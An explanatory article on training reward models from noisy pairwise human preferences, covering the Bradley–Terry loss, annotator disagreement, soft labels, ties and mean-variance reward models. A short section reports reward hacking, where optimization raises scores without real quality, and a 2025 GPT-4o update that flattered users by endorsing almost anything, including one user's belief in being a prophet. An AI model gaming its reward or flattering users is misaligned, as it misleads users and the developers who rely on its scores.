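# Reward-model ensembles and uncertainty-aware ranking losses for noisy human preference labels

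## How reward models learn from pairwise comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that scores an AI system's outputs, such as a chatbot's answers or generated images, to predict how well people would like them. Having people judge every output during training would be too slow and expensive, so developers collect a limited number of human judgments, train the reward model on them, and use its scores in place of further judgments. This procedure is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of fitting language models to human preferences. Developers of image generators use it too.

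Human preference judgments usually take the form of comparisons, in which an annotator sees a prompt and two outputs and picks the better one. Annotators often disagree about which is better, and some pairs are so close that the same person might choose differently on another day. Yet a reward model trained the ordinary way gives each output a single score, with no indication of how reliable that score is. Researchers have tried two remedies. One is to train the reward model with an uncertainty-aware ranking loss, so that it predicts a mean and a variance for each output's score. The other is to train an ensemble of several reward models and treat disagreement among them as a sign that a score may be unreliable. Experiments are needed to determine whether either remedy improves on the ordinary method, which performs well despite its simplicity.

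### From a comparison to a loss

Each training example consists of a prompt, two outputs and a label naming the preferred output. The network processes the prompt with output 1 to produce a score r₁, then does the same with output 2 to produce r₂. For text, Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual method, which is to attach a small linear layer to a pretrained language model. This layer turns the model's internal representation of the whole text into one number. Reward models for images are built similarly. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) put a small network on top of Qwen2-VL, a model that processes images and text together, to score pictures generated from written prompts.

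The difference between the two scores, r₁ − r₂, is the margin. The sigmoid function σ converts it into a probability:

P(output 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A margin of zero gives 0.5, and a large positive margin gives a probability close to 1. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

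loss = −log σ(score of preferred output − score of rejected output)

Suppose the model scores two answers at 3 and 1. The margin is 2, so the model predicts with probability 0.88 that an annotator will prefer the higher-scoring answer. If the annotator picks that answer, the loss is −log 0.88, or 0.13. If the annotator picks the other answer, to which the model gave a probability of 0.12, the loss is 2.13. Equal scores produce a loss of log 2, about 0.69, whichever answer the annotator picks. Training changes the network's weights to lower the average loss over all comparisons.

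The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin has a magnitude equal to the probability the model gave to the rejected output. In the same example, this is 0.12 when the label agrees with the model and 0.88 when it does not, so a label that disagrees produces a gradient about seven times as large. The label may disagree because the model is wrong or because the annotator clicked carelessly, and the loss does not distinguish between the two.

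The pull never exceeds 1, though, because the loss grows only linearly as the model's error gets worse. In *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005) expected this to make the loss more robust to noisy labels than a squared error would be. In *Deep Relative Attributes*, Souri, Noury and Adeli (2015) trained a network on pairs of images to judge qualities such as how comfortable a shoe looks. They also objected that squared error would force the margin towards one fixed value and penalise the network for exceeding it, even when the order was right.

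Developers apply this recipe at very different scales. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model built on a 72-billion-parameter language model and trained for one pass through the data, because longer training brought no benefit. Lambert reports that one pass is the common practice, to guard against overfitting. *OR Else* (2026) describes a much smaller reward model, with about a million trainable parameters on top of a frozen one-billion-parameter language model. After three passes over 8,000 comparisons with the standard loss, it ranked only 60 to 61 percent of its training pairs correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

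### Two origins, one loss

The formula has two names because statisticians and search engineers arrived at it separately. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, trace the much older statistical version to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who rediscovered it independently in 1952. Bradley, who came to it through taste tests, explained in *Paired Comparisons* (1982) that responses to taste, smell or colour are easier to evaluate when people face only a few samples at a time, which also limits sensory fatigue. The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a positive strength π, and the probability that item 1 beats item 2 is π₁ / (π₁ + π₂).

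RankNet came out of web search. According to Microsoft's *RankNet*, a retrospective on the work, the company's researchers and its search team began a joint effort in 2004 to improve the relevance of results, and RankNet was the first ranking algorithm to come of it. Burges and colleagues trained a neural network on pairs of documents returned for the same query. Because the network computed scores from a document's features, it could also rank documents that nobody had ever compared. Their loss compares the predicted probability P = σ(r₁ − r₂) with a target probability t:

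loss = −t log P − (1 − t) log(1 − P)

A hard label, which simply names a winner, sets t to 1 for the preferred output. The second term then vanishes and −log σ(r₁ − r₂) remains. To get from Bradley–Terry to the same place, write each strength as the exponential of a score, π = e^r, and divide top and bottom by e^(r₁):

π₁ / (π₁ + π₂) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

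−log P = −log σ(r₁ − r₂) = log(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

For a reward model, "RankNet loss" and "Bradley–Terry loss" are the same loss, so a method that outperforms one in an experiment has also outperformed the other. Ma and colleagues make this argument in their supplement and reach the correct final expression, but an intermediate line swaps the two scores inside the sigmoid. Anyone who copied that line into code would train the model to prefer the rejected image.

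Burges and colleagues distinguished their approach from Bradley–Terry, which they considered too restrictive because no set of strengths can reproduce a ranking in which A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all with certainty. That is true, but finite scores put through a sigmoid can't produce a probability of exactly 1 either. In practice, a hard label keeps increasing the margin without limit, though by less and less, until training stops or other examples counteract it.

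RankNet's target can also lie between 0 and 1. Burges and colleagues suggested measuring it by asking several people about each pair, which gives what is now called a soft label, the share of annotators who chose each output. They tested only a simple case, adding tied pairs with a target of 0.5 to artificial data. The ties changed the test result by at most 0.2 percentage points at every training size. The data contained no human disagreement, so the experiment provides little evidence about soft labels from real annotators. Still, the ordinary loss has had a way to represent doubt about a pair since 2005.

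One alternative to the Bradley–Terry formula is a model the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. In his model, each item produces a sensation whose strength varies from moment to moment along a normal distribution, and a person reports which of two sensations was stronger. The best-known version gives every item the same variance, and Hamilton and colleagues note that its fitted results are usually very close to those of Bradley–Terry. A reward model that outputs a separate variance for each answer follows Thurstone's idea without assuming equal variances.

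Developers of language models have also modified the loss directly. For Llama 2, Meta added a term that required a wider gap in scores where annotators had expressed a stronger preference, but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns. Lambert concludes that none of the many modifications has become standard, which is a reason for some caution about new ones.

### Only differences count

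Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the margins, so the predicted probabilities and the loss stay the same. The comparisons therefore don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, so a score of 4 has no meaning on its own and a negative score does not mean the answer is bad.

Annotators normally compare outputs for the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt also leaves the loss unchanged. For example, one could add 5 to the scores of all answers about cookery and subtract 20 from those of all answers about tax law. This does not affect the choice among answers to one prompt, but it means the loss gives no direct reason to trust a comparison between the score of a recipe and the score of a tax answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on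 unseen pairs, its calibration (whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies) and the behaviour it leads to, rather than by reading its raw scores as absolute values.

Multiplying the scores changes the predictions. Doubling them turns a margin of 2 into 4 and raises the predicted probability from 0.88 to 0.98. The predicted split of the vote depends on the size of the margin, not on the overall level of the scores.

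The free constant causes problems when there is more than one reward model. Two models can predict identical probabilities for every pair while their scores differ by ten points, and a naive measure of disagreement would show high uncertainty even though the models agree. To prevent this, *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods by researchers at ETH Zurich, adds a term to the loss that keeps scores centred near zero.

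### Two kinds of uncertainty

Label uncertainty, which statisticians call aleatoric, comes from people disagreeing or labelling inconsistently. More data of the same kind makes the estimate of their average preference more precise but does not remove this uncertainty. Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper contained an example in which two judges compared roast pork from pigs raised on three different diets, tasting every pair of diets five times each. The first judge preferred the first diet in only one of its ten comparisons, while the second preferred it in seven of ten. Pooling the judges gives the first diet 8 wins out of 20, which describes neither judge. The analysis found no clear difference between the diets in the pooled data, but it found a clear difference between the judges.

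Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from having too little training data or data that does not represent the outputs the model has to score. More data does help here if it covers those outputs. Ma and colleagues point out that developers trained earlier image reward models mostly on pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and its variants. Such a model will still score a photograph or a picture from a newer kind of generator, but its training data included few relevant comparisons. It therefore has little basis for ranking two photographs, even if people agree perfectly about which is better.

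A variance output is mainly meant to capture label uncertainty, so it is supposed to be large for responses on which annotators' choices are hard to predict. An ensemble is mainly meant to capture model uncertainty, on the assumption that separately trained models will agree where the training data was sufficient to determine the answer and disagree where it was not.

The ordinary loss already allows for some disagreement among annotators. A margin of zero predicts an even split, and a margin of 0.85 predicts that about 70 percent of annotators will prefer the higher-scoring output. *RewardUQ* treats the label as random, with probabilities set by the margin, and the score itself as non-random. A mean-variance reward model adds a second source of randomness, in the scores. This addition is justified only if it explains something about the labels, or about later use of the scores, that randomness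 in the labels alone does not.

### What developers do with the scores

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which generates n outputs for a prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. The generating model does not change, but each answer takes more computation. This can work surprisingly well. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law* reports that choosing the best of 64 answers outperformed a model trained with reinforcement learning in WebGPT, a project on answering questions by browsing the web, perhaps partly because 64 attempts meant visiting many more websites.

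During policy training, the generating model, called the policy, produces outputs and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving the policy too far from the starting model.

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both search for outputs with high scores, and a high score can come from a good output or from an error in the reward model. Stronger optimization finds more of these errors. This leads to overoptimization, also called reward hacking, in which the score keeps rising while true quality stops improving or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labelers, which avoided the expense of collecting many human judgments. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels,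 optimized against the second model, and tracked the gold score. With both methods, too much optimization lowered the gold score.

The problem also affects released products. Lambert's *Lecture 9* discusses an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the chatbot endorse almost anything users told it, including one user's belief that they were a god and a prophet. The training run had looked healthy on OpenAI's own metrics, but the company withdrew the update three days after release. An uncertainty estimate could help in such cases only if it were high for the outputs that the reward model overrates, which is harder to achieve than being roughly right on an average pair.

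## Measuring disagreement in the labels and what it does to a single score

### How often annotators split

Disagreement shows up only when several people judge the same pair. For *Rank-Smoothed Pairwise Learning in Perceptual Quality Assessment* (2020), Talebi, Amid and colleagues collected 17 million answers to about 3 million comparisons of photographs, with at least five raters on each. They asked raters to ignore the content and judge only blur and lighting, which left little room for taste. All five raters agreed on 51 percent of the pairs, compared with the roughly 6 percent expected if they had flipped coins, so they were clearly seeing something in common. They still split 4–1 on 26 percent of the pairs and 3–2 on 23 percent.

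People have more to disagree about when they judge chatbot answers. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual annotations behind two datasets that had previously been released with only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs and could call one answer significantly better, slightly better or tied with the other. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated the answers in about 12,000 pairs for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point gap between the two answers as a slight preference and any larger gap as a significant one.

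A pair counts as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. By that definition, 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other. The share of pairs with any disagreement is presumably higher than 39 and 24 percent, because the definition excludes pairs on which every preference was slight.

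Raw percentages are hard to compare across datasets, since people agree more often by luck when they have fewer options. Several statistics correct for this with the same basic formula:

agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Cohen's kappa measures how much two annotators agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Its quadratic version penalises a disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings. Zhang and colleagues report low quadratic kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

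Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of annotators and can treat a large gap between two scores as worse disagreement than a small one. In *EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators scored edited images from 1 to 4, once for following the instruction and once for visual quality. In the training set, EditReward-Data, alpha was 0.676 for instruction following and 0.572 for visual quality. (The 0.668 and 0.597 in the paper's discussion cover the training set and a benchmark together.) Fleiss' kappa, which treats a 3 against a 4 as just as much disagreement as a 1 against a 4, was 0.416 and 0.320 on the same ratings. Agreement therefore varied more with the choice of statistic than with the question, though it was lower for visual quality on both statistics.

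For images generated from text, Ma and colleagues report an average "convergence" of 59.9 percent in HPDv2, an older dataset, and 76.5 percent in HPDv3, the one they built for HPSv3. They describe convergence as agreement among annotators on pairs with the same prompt. They give no formula, so we can only guess how the figures were calculated and can't compare them with a kappa or an alpha. Convergence may be the chance that two annotators of the same pair agree. If every pair split alike, 59.9 percent would then correspond to a vote of about 72 to 28, and 76.5 percent to about 86 to 14. The average share of votes for the winning image doesn't fit, because ten people voting at random would produce an average of about 62 percent, which is higher than the figure for HPDv2 and its ten annotators.

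The rise in agreement from 59.9 to 76.5 percent may have causes other than more careful labelling. Before labelling HPDv3, annotators had to give the accepted answer on at least 16 of 20 test pairs that professional artists had judged, which selects people with similar taste. The dataset also compares real photographs and images from recent generators with images from much older generators, so many of its pairs are probably easy to judge.

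### Why they split

Labels may disagree because an annotator clicked carelessly, the pair was hard to judge, or two attentive people wanted different things. To find out which of these matters most, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each of their datasets and drew up a list of causes. Three of them then applied the list to 50 new pairs from each dataset. The table gives the main causes, and a pair can have more than one.

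| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| One answer refuses, the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

People really do differ in the length, formatting and aesthetics they want. Asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and neither length is wrong. Ambiguous requests are hard to label. When one user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one answer described itself as a robust and scalable server and the other imitated the server's command prompt. An annotator had to guess which the user meant. Ma and colleagues found that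 annotators of pictures also often failed to agree on prompts with conflicting interpretations.

The last row refers to false or broken content in the answers, which some annotators notice and others miss or forgive. Overlooking a false statement is a mistake, unlike preferring short answers. But the list has no category for careless clicks.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences and not from annotator error, with more than 75 percent of cases influenced by factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request. Their method can't fully support this, because they looked for differences between two answers that might explain a split, and almost any two answers differ in length or layout. A split caused by a random click could therefore be mistaken for a difference in preference. Showing the same pair to the same person twice would give a better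 estimate of how many votes are mistakes. The three researchers also agreed only moderately about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Still, the examples make it hard to believe that disagreement is mostly noise, and a developer who assumes it is will remove a lot of real information.

Better-paid or better-trained annotators make fewer mistakes, and clearer instructions settle some hard cases, but neither removes differences in preference, such as how long an answer should be. A ranking loss receives only the votes, so it can't distinguish between these causes of disagreement.

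### When a single score becomes overconfident

Suppose ten annotators compare answers A and B, and seven prefer A. Write m for the margin, the score of A minus the score of B, and t for the share of votes that went to A. Averaged over the ten votes, the RankNet loss is:

loss(m) = −t log σ(m) − (1 − t) log σ(−m)

The slope of this loss is σ(m) − t, so the loss reaches its lowest point where σ(m) = t:

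m = ln(t / (1 − t)) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

At that margin, the predicted probability matches the vote split. A model that gives each answer a single score can therefore learn the right probability with the ordinary loss, provided it is trained on all the votes.

Many developers replace the votes with the majority's choice. This sets t to 1, and the slope becomes σ(m) − 1, which is negative at every finite margin, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and no finite margin minimizes it. At a margin of 5, the model predicts 99.3 percent for A, and its training loss is only 0.007. Its loss against the ten actual votes is 1.51. A model that scored the two answers equally would have a loss of 0.69 on those votes, which is lower than the loss at any margin above about 1.8.

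Collecting a single vote per pair can lead to the same result more slowly. Among 1,000 pairs of this kind with one label each, about 700 labels will agree with the majority view and 300 will not. If the network can't tell the pairs apart, it has to give them all the same margin, and the best margin is again 0.85. But a network with enough capacity can memorize each pair after enough passes through the data. It can then keep raising 700 margins and keep pushing the other 300 further below zero, without limit. The training loss approaches zero while the model becomes extremely confident about all 1,000 pairs and wrong about the majority view in 300 of them. This is another reason for the common practice of stopping after one pass.

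Zhang and colleagues saw part of this effect in practice. They trained two reward models on MultiPref from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, one with majority labels and the other with every annotator's vote as a separate example. They then measured the probability each model gave to the answer it favoured. On pairs where no annotator opposed the majority, this probability averaged 0.79 with majority labels and 0.67 with all votes. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, the averages were 0.66 and 0.58. A larger published model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, averaged 0.76 on those ties.

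Keeping all the votes made the model's predictions less extreme, but both versions remained about as decisive on pairs that split the annotators as on pairs that did not. The derivation above applies to pairs whose votes are available for training. On a new pair, the model has to predict disagreement from the text alone, and the choice of label does not guarantee that it will learn to do so.

### What a correct margin leaves out

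Even if a reward model predicts every vote share perfectly, a margin of zero can mean two very different things. Two bland, nearly identical product photographs might split the vote 5–5 because nobody cares which one they pick. Another example in MultiPref is a request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer says there are none, and the other lists some. If those answers also split the vote 5–5, it would probably be because half of the annotators objected strongly to each one.

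The two photographs would get equal scores, and so would the two answers about the pet, even though a developer can safely show users either photograph while either answer will upset many people. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe the problem as shrinkage, since a Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by bringing two scores closer together, which it also does when two outputs are equally good.

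Annotations sometimes contain enough information to distinguish indifference from disagreement. If annotators can report ties and preference strength, a pair of responses they find about equally good should receive ties and slight preferences, while a pair they disagree about should receive strong preferences in both directions. Reducing these labels to a vote share discards the distinction. A reward model with a second output, such as a variance, might be able to represent it. Methods that keep a single score can't, although they can reduce overconfidence.

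### Soft labels and label smoothing

The most direct remedy is to use the vote share as the target. Fang and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each side:

t = (votes for A + ½ × ties) / all votes

The loss is then the one derived above, with its minimum at a margin of ln(t / (1 − t)). This amounts to training on every vote separately, except that each pair has equal weight regardless of how many votes it received. Fang and colleagues also discard pairs whose votes are evenly split, which removes the examples that most directly train the model to give a margin of zero.

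Soft labels cost more because several people have to judge each pair, and a small panel gives only a rough estimate of the wider population's preferences. If 70 percent of people prefer A, the share measured from ten annotators has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, and five annotators will all choose A about 17 percent of the time. A unanimous vote sets t to 1, which makes the best margin unbounded again. This would apply to half of the photograph pairs that Talebi and colleagues studied.

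Their solution was to mix the vote share with a second probability:

target = α × (vote share) + (1 − α) × (probability from the overall ranking)

Rank Centrality computes the overall ranking from all the comparisons at once. It simulates a random walk from image to image and treats the time spent at each one as a measure of its strength. Predictions of the majority vote were most accurate with α near 0.5 and least accurate with the ranking alone. In simulations, the best α rose with the number of votes per pair, as expected if the ranking mainly compensates for having few votes. The method suits collections in which each image appears in many comparisons, 24 in this case. It is less useful for chatbot answers, which are usually compared with only a few others for the same prompt and are not ranked against answers to other prompts.

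Label smoothing replaces the second probability with one half for every pair. A hard label of 1 becomes 1 − ε, where ε is a small number the developer chooses, and the margin now has a stopping point:

m = ln((1 − ε) / ε)

The loss is lowest at a score gap of ln 9, or about 2.20, when ε = 0.1, and at about 2.94 when ε = 0.05. Beyond that point the loss rises again, so even a memorized label can't produce an arbitrarily large gap. Smoothing needs no extra annotators, but it sets the same limit for a pair that everyone agreed on and a pair that split 6–4. To get the 7–3 pair right, ε would have to be 0.3, and the model would then predict a 70–30 split on unanimous pairs too.

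### Ties and graded preferences

Some developers treat a tie as a third outcome. The usual formula, which Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, adds a number λ of at least 1 to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + λe^(r_B))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A preferred) − P(B preferred)

Setting λ to 1 rules out ties and restores the ordinary model. With λ = 2 and equal scores, the model gives a probability of one third each to A, B and a tie. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) object in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that λ is an extra setting to tune, that finer scales would need several more, and that a reward model doesn't need to predict ties. A further weakness is that λ is the same for all pairs, so the predicted chance of a tie depends only on the margin, and the dull photographs and the answers about the pet still get identical predictions.

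When two edited images tie, with one following the instruction better and the other looking better, Wu and colleagues put the pair into the training data twice, with opposite winners. They argue that this makes the model learn the trade-off between the two qualities, and they report a smoother training curve. But their ranking loss combines both qualities into one probability P before comparing images, and the two copies together contribute −log P − log(1 − P), which is lowest at P = 0.5. This is the same as giving the pair a soft label of one half and counting it twice.

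Ordinal feedback extends soft labels to strengths of preference. Liu and colleagues turn an annotator's verdict into a number, for example 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for "same", and use it as t in the ordinary loss. This works with one annotator per pair if the numbers average out to the share of people who prefer A.

The benefit of letting annotators answer "same" is less noise around the same average label. Suppose 80 percent of annotators choose A when they must name a winner. The label is then 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. If annotators may also answer "same", scored as 0.5, and 60 percent choose A while 40 percent answer "same", the average is still 0.8 but the variance is only 0.06.

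The proviso is hard to meet because strength of preference and extent of agreement are different things. If everyone agreed that A is slightly better, the true share preferring A would be 100 percent, but every label would be 0.75. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75 percent of people would prefer A. Annotators would then have to predict other people's preferences, which is harder than stating their own.

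The test of this idea used two small language models and 80,000 existing comparisons. A much larger reward model supplied a preference probability for each pair. The training target was either that probability or a coarser label drawn from it at random, with two, three or five levels. Each combination was trained five times and measured for accuracy on held-out pairs from the same data and on RewardBench, a separate test of reward models.

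| Label for each pair | Llama 3.2 1B, held-out | Llama 3.2 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2 2B, held-out | Gemma 2 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Full probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

On held-out pairs, the differences are about the size of the variation between runs. On RewardBench, adding the "same" option improved accuracy by about 3.5 points for both models, and using five levels added little more. No human gave any of these labels, and the model that supplied the probabilities led the RewardBench ranking at the time, so finer labels also passed on more of a strong model's judgment. Labels from annotators who use "slightly better" inconsistently might help much less.

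A second experiment by Liu and colleagues shows overconfidence more clearly, and ranking accuracy alone would not have revealed it. They fixed the training set at 32,768 pairs and varied the proportion of ties. With no ties, Gemma ranked 93.6 percent of held-out pairs correctly, but its cross-entropy (the soft-label loss, measured here against the larger model's probabilities) was 6.48. Predicting 50 percent for every pair would have scored 0.69. When a quarter of the training pairs were ties, the loss fell to 0.60 for Gemma and from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama. Accuracy on RewardBench changed much less, by 1.7 points for Gemma and 0.1 for Llama, and it was slightly lower with half the pairs tied than with none.

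### Dropping or down-weighting contested pairs

The last option is to let doubtful pairs count for less, by multiplying each pair's loss by a weight w between 0 and 1:

loss = −w log σ(score of preferred output − score of rejected output)

*dipIQ* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2017) used an early version to train an image-quality model, weighting each pair of images by w = 1 − U, where U measures doubt about the label. The labels came from three automatic quality measures instead of people. A pair got full weight if all three measures put the images at least 20 points apart on a scale of roughly 100, half weight if the smallest gap was 10 points, and almost none if the smallest gap was close to zero.

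Lowering a pair's weight reduces its influence when it conflicts with other pairs, which is useful if its label is likely to be wrong. It does not change the margin at which the pair's own loss is lowest. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and halving the weight only makes the slope half as steep. Training on that pair therefore still pushes the margin up without limit, but more slowly.

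Dropping a pair means setting w to 0. This removes careless labels, but it also removes the minority's views and examples that a model could use to learn what a close call looks like. The remaining pairs are those people agreed on, and all of them push the model towards large margins. If a developer filters the test set the same way, accuracy will also look better because the hard pairs are gone.

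Filtering is nonetheless common. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta's annotators for Llama 3 recorded four strengths of preference, and the company then merged the two strongest and discarded the rest. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues kept newly annotated pairs only if they had a confidence score of at least 0.95. This score differs from the share of votes, since one of their examples has eight votes out of nine and a score of 0.98. The training set of 1.5 million pairs included 652,000 of these, plus 250,000 that a filtering model selected from HPDv2. Ma and colleagues designed their uncertainty-aware loss to cope with inconsistent annotation, but they had already removed much of the inconsistency from these 902,000 pairs. Most of the remaining inconsistency must have been in the other 620,000, which came from two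 older datasets and from the choices of Midjourney users.

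## Training a reward model to output a mean and a variance

A mean-variance reward model changes the model's output, whereas soft labels, label smoothing and filtering change its training targets. It represents an answer's score as a normal distribution rather than a single number, with a mean for how good the answer is and a standard deviation for how far the score could plausibly lie from that mean. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (PURM; Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) developed this version for language models, and HPSv3 (Ma and colleagues) adapted it to images as "uncertainty-aware ranking". The hope is that the spread of the scores can account for part of a contested label, so that one doubtful vote moves the means less during training.

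### From two distributions to one probability

Sun and colleagues give the network's final linear layer two outputs instead of one and treat them as the mean and the logarithm of the standard deviation. The second output adds only 4,096 weights to the 8-billion-parameter Llama model they trained.

Write μ₁ and s₁ for the mean and standard deviation of output 1, μ₂ and s₂ for those of output 2, and N(r; μ, s²) for the normal density. The probability that an annotator prefers output 1 is then:

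P = ∫∫ σ(r₁ − r₂) N(r₁; μ₁, s₁²) N(r₂; μ₂, s₂²) dr₁ dr₂

This is the ordinary preference probability σ(r₁ − r₂), averaged over every pair of scores that the two distributions could produce, with more likely pairs given more weight.

The sigmoid depends only on the difference z = r₁ − r₂, so one of the two integrals can go. Replace r₁ with z + r₂. For a fixed z, the product of the two densities is the exponential of a quadratic in r₂. Completing the square and integrating over r₂ leaves a normal density in z:

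P = ∫ σ(z) N(z; m, s²) dz, where m = μ₁ − μ₂ and s² = s₁² + s₂²

The difference of two independent normal variables is also normal. Its mean is the difference of their means, and its variance is the sum of their variances. The quantity m takes the place of the margin.

Suppose two answers have means of 3 and 1. If both standard deviations are 0, the formula reduces to the ordinary model and gives a probability of 0.88 that the first answer is preferred. If both are 2, the combined standard deviation s is √8, or about 2.83, and the probability drops to 0.73. The loss for a label that contradicts the model is then 1.29, compared with 2.13 under the RankNet loss, but the loss for a label that agrees with the model is 0.32 instead of 0.13.

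Multiplying the two densities assumes that the scores vary independently, which is doubtful for answers to the same prompt. If some annotators dislike long answers and both answers are long, those annotators mark both down, and the effect cancels when they compare the two. The variance of the difference would be s₁² + s₂² minus twice the covariance, which is positive in this example, so the formula would overstate how much people disagree. A network that scores one output at a time can't predict the covariance.

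### Computing the average

The integral has no simple exact formula, so Sun and colleagues estimate it by drawing 1,000 values of z for each pair and averaging over them. Training also requires the gradient of this average with respect to m and s, which a random number generator doesn't provide. The reparameterization trick solves this by drawing noise ε from a standard normal distribution, which doesn't depend on the network, and then computing z = m + sε. A small increase in m raises z by the same amount, and a small increase in s changes z by ε times the increase, so gradients can be computed for both.

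In pseudocode, with K draws per pair:

```
mu_w, log_sd_w = reward_model(prompt, preferred)
mu_l, log_sd_l = reward_model(prompt, rejected)

m = mu_w - mu_l
s = sqrt(exp(2 * log_sd_w) + exp(2 * log_sd_l))

eps = standard_normal(K, batch_size)
z = m + s * eps

log_p = logsumexp(log_sigmoid(z), over the K draws) - log(K)
loss = -mean(log_p, over the batch)
```

The draws add almost nothing to the cost, because the large network runs only once per output and the 1,000 draws are single numbers.

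A closed approximation avoids the draws altogether. The sigmoid has nearly the same shape as the cumulative normal distribution function Φ once the horizontal axis is rescaled: σ(x) ≈ Φ(x√(π/8)). The average of Φ over a normal distribution has an exact formula, and converting the answer back into a sigmoid gives:

P ≈ σ(m / √(1 + πs²/8))

For the pair above, the approximation gives 0.728, and the exact value is 0.726. It is slightly less accurate when the means are further apart. With the same standard deviations and means 5 apart, it gives 0.92, and the exact probability is 0.93. These errors are small compared with the noise in human labels. The formula accounts for variance by dividing the margin by a number greater than 1, so the model predicts as if the two answers were closer in quality.

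### Thurstone's older form

Thurstone's 1927 model, in which a person reports the stronger of two varying sensations, leads to a similar formula without the sigmoid:

P = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

For means 2 apart and standard deviations of 2, Thurstone's model gives a win probability of 0.76, compared with 0.73 for PURM. The results differ because PURM has an extra source of randomness. In Thurstone's model, the stronger sensation always wins once both values are drawn, whereas in PURM a response whose drawn score is 2 higher wins only 88 percent of the time. PURM therefore behaves roughly like Thurstone's model with an extra variance of 8/π, about 2.5, added to every comparison.

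That extra variance matters when the standard deviations are small. If the means are 2 apart and the combined standard deviation is 0.5, Thurstone's formula gives the weaker answer about a 3 in 100,000 chance of being preferred, so a single contrary label produces a loss of 10.4 and dominates the batch. Under PURM, the same label produces a loss of about 2.05. The gradient of PURM's loss with respect to the margin never exceeds 1, as with RankNet, whereas the gradient in Thurstone's form has no upper limit. PURM's sigmoid form is therefore safer with labels from careless annotators.

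### What the variance does to the gradients

A larger variance always moves the predicted probability towards one half. If the preferred answer has the higher mean, this lowers the probability of the label and raises the loss, so training shrinks both standard deviations. If the preferred answer has the lower mean, a larger variance raises the probability of the label and lowers the loss, so training increases both standard deviations.

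Sun and colleagues explain this by the curvature of the sigmoid, though they swap the usual meanings of "convex" and "concave". They also offer the intuition that a model should become more certain about the pairs it gets right and less certain about those it gets wrong.

The table shows this calculation for means that differ by 2. The rows labelled "pull" give the size of the gradient with respect to the margin, and the last two rows give the push on the logarithm of each standard deviation.

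| | RankNet loss | PURM loss, both standard deviations 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, label agrees with the means | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Loss, label contradicts them | 2.13 | 1.29 |
| Pull on the margin, label agrees | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Pull on the margin, label contradicts | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| Push on each log standard deviation, label agrees | none | 0.10 downwards |
| Push on each log standard deviation, label contradicts | none | 0.27 upwards |

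With a standard deviation of 2 on each answer, the contrary label produces a gradient less than three times as large as the agreeing one, instead of about seven times. The method is useful in practice because a careless label does less damage when the model's uncertainty about the pair is already high.

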